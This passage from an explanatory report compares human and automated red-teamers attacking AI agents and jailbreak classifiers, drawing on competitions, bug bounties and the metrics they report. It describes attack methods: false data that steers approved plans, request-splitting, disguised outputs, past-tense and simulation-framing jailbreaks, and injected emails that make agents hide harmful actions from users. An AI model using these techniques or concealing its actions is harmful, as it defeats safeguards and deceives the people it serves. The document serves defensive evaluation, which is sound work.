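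*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees, control-flow integrity and data-flow integrity. CaMeL-style designs provide control-flow integrity, which means that the agent takes only actions in the approved plan. Data-flow integrity fails when false data steers an approved plan down the path the attacker prefers. A harness that only hides instructions in emails would record an ASR of 0% on the caterer example and miss this weakness. To find it, the harness needs attack goals that the plan already allows, scenarios in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads, and an attacker model that tries false data as well as instructions.

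## People and stronger models as attackers, compared with harnesses

A person attacking the office agent can switch from hidden instructions to false information as soon as the idea occurs to them. A harness switches only if its attacker model generates the new approach or someone rewrites the program. But a person gets bored after a few dozen failures, while a harness can make thousands of attempts overnight. Several groups have measured how much these differences matter.

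### One search against a crowd

Nasr and colleagues made the most direct comparison by holding a competition alongside their automated tests of the twelve defences. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They typed injections into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned straight away whether the attack had worked. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

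The competition and the evolutionary search had 29 scenarios in common. People collectively broke all of them, and the search broke 69%. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The search therefore did about as well as a strong individual. It trailed the best person by about two scenarios, and a second run might have closed that gap.

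The comparison with the whole crowd is much less even. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and it counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search had only one run per scenario. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of success, the crowd would succeed 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also describe people as more efficient because the best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but that count appears to leave out everyone else's failures.

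The search had the same query limit in every scenario, while the human competitors chose where to spend their time. The search also received classifier feedback that the competitors never saw. Because the competitors succeeded in every scenario, the comparison couldn't reveal any weakness that only the search would find.

### Why success per submission misleads

Competition organisers often report the share of submissions that succeeded. For one pair of tasks, Nasr and colleagues ran the same challenge with and without PromptGuard, the small classifier that made little difference to their search. These are some of the results:

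| Agent's model | Successful submissions, no guardrail | Successful submissions, PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Command A Reasoning | 5.4% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 1.4% | 1.3% |

PromptGuard only blocks text, so it is unlikely to have made Gemini 2.5 Flash more than twice as easy to attack. More likely, the competitors behaved differently in the two challenges. Some may have reused a working attack from one challenge in the other, or kept submitting shortened versions of it to get a higher score.

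Suppose 100 competitors each fail nine times and succeed on the tenth try. If they stop there, 10% of submissions succeed. If each of them then submits five shorter versions that also work, the success rate rises to 40% (600 of 1,500), although the agent is no weaker. A crowd of beginners, or one person resubmitting a useless attack with a script, would lower the rate.

The rate sometimes falls as expected when a defence is added. With MELON, which runs the agent twice, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. But a developer can't tell from the rate alone how much of such a fall comes from the defence. The share of scenarios that anyone broke, along with the number of people and hours it took, is harder to distort in this way.

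### Open competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a much larger competition. Over a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. They could use jailbreaks and prompt injections. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and people got every model to show every type of forbidden behaviour.

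About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues count success per user session instead, which gives an average of 12.7%. On that measure, prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A developer who tested only direct attacks would therefore have missed the agents' more serious weakness.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. With one attempt per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten attempts most models failed on nearly all of them. A fixed set of attacks can therefore be a demanding test while it is new, if skilled people wrote it against strong models.

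Such competitions are also cheap. The prize fund was $171,800, or about ten cents per attempt and less than three dollars per success. These figures exclude the cost of running the agents, and they are low only because most competitors win little or nothing for their time.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer competition that tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts. An attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without showing any sign of it in its final reply. For example, an email might get the agent to mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

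Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human competitors broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 behaviours in the main rounds and Opus 4.5 on 13. The organisers made attacks easier than normal by letting competitors read the whole conversation before the injection and know exactly which tool call to aim for.

Attacks that worked on strong models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. The organisers replayed 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 against the other models, and they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tests a strong agent only with attacks collected on a weak one will therefore learn very little about it.

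### Long tests of a single guardrail

Competitors who can choose among a dozen models tend to attack the easy ones. Anthropic instead had people attack one guardrail for weeks (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The guardrail was a pair of classifiers that checked a chatbot's inputs and outputs for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field such as chemical weapons.

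The company invited 405 people to seek answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for getting them. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six with a level of detail similar to that model's.

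This early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also describes a public test of a less restrictive version, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers held for the first five days. In the last two days of the test, four participants got past all eight questions, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on the test.

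The two results are compatible with equally robust classifiers, even before allowing for the different questions. Only 183 people actively took part in the first test. If each had the same 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak as a participant in the second test, there would be a 58% chance that all 183 failed.

The public test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

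Further testing found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. One split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and the other disguised the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the redesign that followed, in which a classifier reads the request and the reply together. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

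| Version | Attempts by people | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version, with a probe inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final version has the lowest rate, but the counts are small. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final version may well be better, but this test doesn't establish that. The results do show that a guardrail can make human attackers work hard without getting in users' way. The single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computation.

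Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The 569,000 attempts were a good measure of what the bounty's participants could do, but they poorly predicted whether those experts would succeed.

### Typing against scripting

Human and automated attacks are hard to separate even within a bounty. Participants in the last test in the table made an attempt every 32 seconds on average, so many attempts were probably scripted or small changes to earlier ones.

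Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, tried to separate the two. They studied 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models, for instance by getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who typed everything by hand.

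Persistence accounts for much of this. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. In one case, a script got the protected data on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Manual successes were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, partly because people rarely write scripts for challenges they can solve in two minutes.

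How Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions probably exaggerates the advantage of automation. Their first rule labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who tried a challenge five times and lost interest therefore counts as a manual failure. People who can write attack scripts are also likely to be more skilled to begin with.

The automated group includes users who combined manual and automated attacks on the same challenge. They did worse (63.1%) than users who only automated (76.9%), but many of them may have turned to scripts only after failing by hand, which would mean their challenges were harder. The gap therefore doesn't show that human ideas hurt their results.

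These results are consistent with the competition in which people beat the search. That competition compared one automated search with everybody's best attempt, whereas Crucible compares individuals with and without scripts. Somebody also had to write each script and decide what it should try, so the 69.5% reflects people with tools more than machines working alone.

### Stronger models as attackers

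A strong attacker model, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, can make some of those decisions itself. OpenAI also trained a model to attack its Atlas browser agent, and reported that it used some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. Dziemian and colleagues mention another trained attacker, Shade, which Anthropic has used to evaluate frontier models. Shade comes from Gray Swan, the company that ran their competition.

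Both people and an automated attacker have tested Claude Opus 4.5, which allows a rough comparison. In the competition, 0.5% of people's attempts succeeded, and about 12,000 attempts broke 13 of 37 behaviours (35%). Anthropic reports that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred.

Some of the gap comes from the definition of success. In the competition, Opus 4.5 did what the attacker wanted in roughly 2% of attempts, but only about a quarter of those counted, because the reply also had to hide it well enough. The organisers had also switched off the model's reasoning, and the two tests used different scenarios. So the figures don't prove that the automated attacker was better than people, but they are a good reason not to assume that a public competition always comes closest to the worst case.

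A developer can train its own attacker on the target for weeks, show it the agent's private reasoning, and let it fail millions of times without anyone blocking its account. Few outsiders have these advantages, so in these respects the attacker tests the target more harshly than most real attackers could. Its weakness is that trained attackers tend to settle on one style.

Outsiders can catch up in general ability when someone releases a stronger open model, because anyone can download it and remove its refusals. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest their existing systems after each such release. An ordinary criminal can now use stronger attacker models than were available when a guardrail passed its tests a year ago.

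### Inventing attacks and repeating them

The largest group of near-identical successful attacks in the 2026 competition came from one person. Their template presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and with small changes it worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours and on nine models. People are best at this kind of transfer, where someone finds an idea that works once, guesses why it worked, and tries it somewhere quite different.

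Many harnesses treat each goal as a separate problem and carry nothing over from the last one. A shared memory of successful strategies, like the one that helped Gemini 4 Argon, partly fixes this.

Panfilov and colleagues list several strategies that people discovered and that automated methods do not naturally produce, such as asking about a harmful act in the past tense or spreading a request over several messages. These strategies worked on many models. But Panfilov and colleagues also point out that people often miss strange-looking inputs that gradient-based methods find. A person would have no reason to type a string of apparent nonsense, for example.

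The evidence that people are more inventive than harnesses is reasonably good for harnesses that prompt general-purpose models, but weaker for the best trained attackers. If OpenAI's report about its browser attacker holds more widely, people are no longer the only ones who invent attacks.

People also notice problems outside the part of the system under test. During Anthropic's first bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful reply, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) reach the user. A harness that attacked a laboratory copy of the classifier would have missed this deployment fault.

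Harnesses are better at tedious work. They can try an attack in 40 languages, repeat it 50 times to measure how reliably it works, and run the same test on next week's version. A developer can also set them to spread attempts evenly, whereas competitors tend to concentrate on whatever wins prizes. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro worked again only about half the time or somewhat more when replayed on the same model, so measuring reliability takes more repetition than most people would do by hand.

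### Are people losing their edge?

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that people will become less effective as red teamers. This forecast applies most strongly to target models that score well above 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, the score they assigned to a human red teamer.

If capability protects a model against people, attacks on more capable models should succeed less often in the competitions. Zou and colleagues found little evidence that they do. GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to break, and o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness.

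In the 2026 competition, the correlation between people's success rate against a model and the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was −0.31. The forecast predicts a negative correlation, but this one was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet people's success rates were 8.5% against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

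However, 13 models are too few to rule the forecast out. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be between about −0.74, which would strongly support the forecast, and 0.29. Comparisons within a model family, where training is more similar, fit the forecast better. Attack success rates were 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, in order of increasing capability. When the organisers replayed attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

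The defenders' apparent progress between the two competitions may also partly reflect fewer attempts and a harder task for the attackers. In spring 2025, people broke every model on every behaviour, while in the later competition they broke the best model on only 13 of 37. The earlier competitors made about 82,000 attempts per model on average, compared with 12,000 on Opus 4.5, and they didn't usually have to hide what the agent had done. The later competitors also didn't seem to be running out of successful attacks, since successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts on every model, including Opus 4.5.

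People now seem to need more attempts per success against the best-trained models, which matches part of the forecast. The results don't show that greater capability is the cause, or that people as a group have become ineffective. The newest models in these competitions are well behind GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon, so nobody has yet tested the forecast on models that capable, where its prediction is boldest.

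If people keep succeeding when they attack with a model's help, the forecast could still be right about people working alone, but it would be of little use to a developer who has to stop model-assisted attacks.

### When a harness can stand in for a strong attacker

A developer can measure how well a harness replaces people by running it on goals that people have already achieved. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 shared scenarios. For the office agent, suppose people in a competition find successful attacks for 40 goals, and the developer then runs the harness on the same version of the agent without showing it those attacks. If the harness achieves 28 of the goals, its estimated power on weaknesses that people can find is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 83%.

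The 12 misses are worth reading one by one. If people succeeded with ideas that the harness also tried, the harness may only need more attempts or a better attacker model. If nine of the 12 rely on false information and the harness never tried that kind of attack, more attempts won't help. Until someone adds it, the harness's results can't be used to estimate how often people would succeed with it.

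A harness that does well on this check is a reasonable substitute when the strategies are known and the aim is to measure how well the target resists many versions of them. A rule should be able to judge success automatically, as it can with a calendar entry. The attacker model should know how the guardrail works, and it should either be at least as capable as the agent or be trained against the current version of the target. Under those conditions, a harness may well be a tougher attacker than most people because it will keep trying after hundreds of variations.

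A harness is a poor substitute for skilled people when the target is a new kind of agent that no skilled person has attacked yet, because nobody knows which strategies the harness should include. It is also a poor substitute when a program can't easily recognise success, or when the weakness may be in the surrounding software. When a single break would be very serious, as with Anthropic's weapons classifiers, a developer needs both kinds of attacker, preferably working together. The people who broke the two-stage classifiers were experts using automated tools.

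People's time is best spent on versions the harness can no longer break, and on large changes such as a new tool or data source. A competition takes weeks to organise, while a developer may change a guardrail several times a month, so most versions will be tested only with a harness.
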